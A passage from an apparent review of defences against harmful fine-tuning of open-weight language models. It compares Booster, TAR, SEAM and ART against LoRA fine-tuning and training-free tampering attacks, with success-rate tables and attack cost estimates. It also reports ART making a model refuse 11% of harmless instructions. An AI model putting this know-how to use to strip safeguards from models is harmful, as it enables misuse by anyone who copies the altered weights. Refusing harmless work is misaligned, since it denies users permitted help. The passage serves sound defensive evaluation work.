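Tuning helped substantially in some cases. Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. A simplified version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also usually reduced the loss of ability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Booster lowered exam accuracy by 14 points before tuning and 8 points after. But every defended model, tuned or not, still had a harm score of at least 0.82 against the full-strength LoRA attack.

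So a defence can be worthless for open weights and still useful to a fine-tuning service. A service sets the number of steps and the learning rate, and its filter may well keep the harmful share of the data near 2%. If the service finds that Booster works on its own model within those limits, Booster's failure against stronger attacks matters much less.

The weaker test changed both the number of steps and the share of harmful data, so it doesn't show which change caused the different result. A provider should test at the highest values it allows, and test again whenever it raises them.

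### Tampering without fine-tuning

Designers of defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that an attacker has to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that training is often unnecessary. They attacked models defended with TAR or SEAM, using two well-known techniques that involve no training. On BeaverTails requests, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM, from 5% to 28% with TAR, and from 13% to 86% with no defence.

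These figures favour the attacker, because a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the attack worked. With a single version chosen in advance, the rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. The TAR results are also uncertain because the paper gives a HarmBench success rate of 33% in one place and 77% in another for what appears to be the same search.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that attacks that involved no training substantially increased harmful answers from three models. One of the models had a self-destructive safeguard, and another had received safety training during pretraining. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights before releasing a model.

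Kuo and colleagues propose a countermeasure called ART, which simulates one of these attacks in an inner loop and trains the model to withstand it. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, alone and together with TAR:

| Attack success rate | No added defence | TAR | ART | TAR and ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 76.6% | 50.4% | 76.8% | 43.0% |
| Tampering without training | 99.0% | 83.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

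ART made the attack it simulates less successful but had no effect on fine-tuning attacks. ART and TAR combined still failed against both attacks much of the time. TAR did much worse here than in the main tests, presumably because the training setup was different. ART also made a small Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from zero, although adding ART to TAR reduced such refusals.

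Both defences left harmful knowledge in the model, and fine-tuning is only one way to bring it out. A developer who claims that open weights are safe has to test the others too. A fine-tuning service that keeps its weights private is less exposed, since its customers can't alter the weights directly.

### Raising an attacker's cost

Developers of these defences can reply that they never promised to stop every attack. RepNoise's developers said that high learning rates could break it, and the published version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that their results show progress is possible. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases and that protection against accidental damage is worthwhile, but they object to claims that go beyond what was tested.

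Making attacks require more compute is a reasonable goal, but the number of training steps is a poor measure of compute. Qi and colleagues estimate that one of their 1,000-step attacks on TAR took about $9 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. At typical efficiency, that is around 40 minutes on one of the H100 GPUs they used, although the attack needs several GPUs to have enough memory. Forty such runs, as many as in one TamperBench search, would take about 25 GPU-hours. That would deter a casual user but would be unlikely to deter an organised group.

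Besides computation, an attacker needs suitable data and enough skill to fix a run that fails. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, points out that an AI model could help with this engineering work. The attacker also has to succeed only once, because anyone can copy the altered weights after someone publishes them. Even if a defence makes the attack ten times as expensive, people who copy the weights don't bear that expense.

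A developer whose defence relies on making attacks expensive should report the total cost of the cheapest successful attack, including failed attempts, and the size of the largest search that found no successful attack. If that cost is low, the developer also needs to know how dangerous the model is without its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that the leading developers of open-weight models were testing this danger thoroughly.
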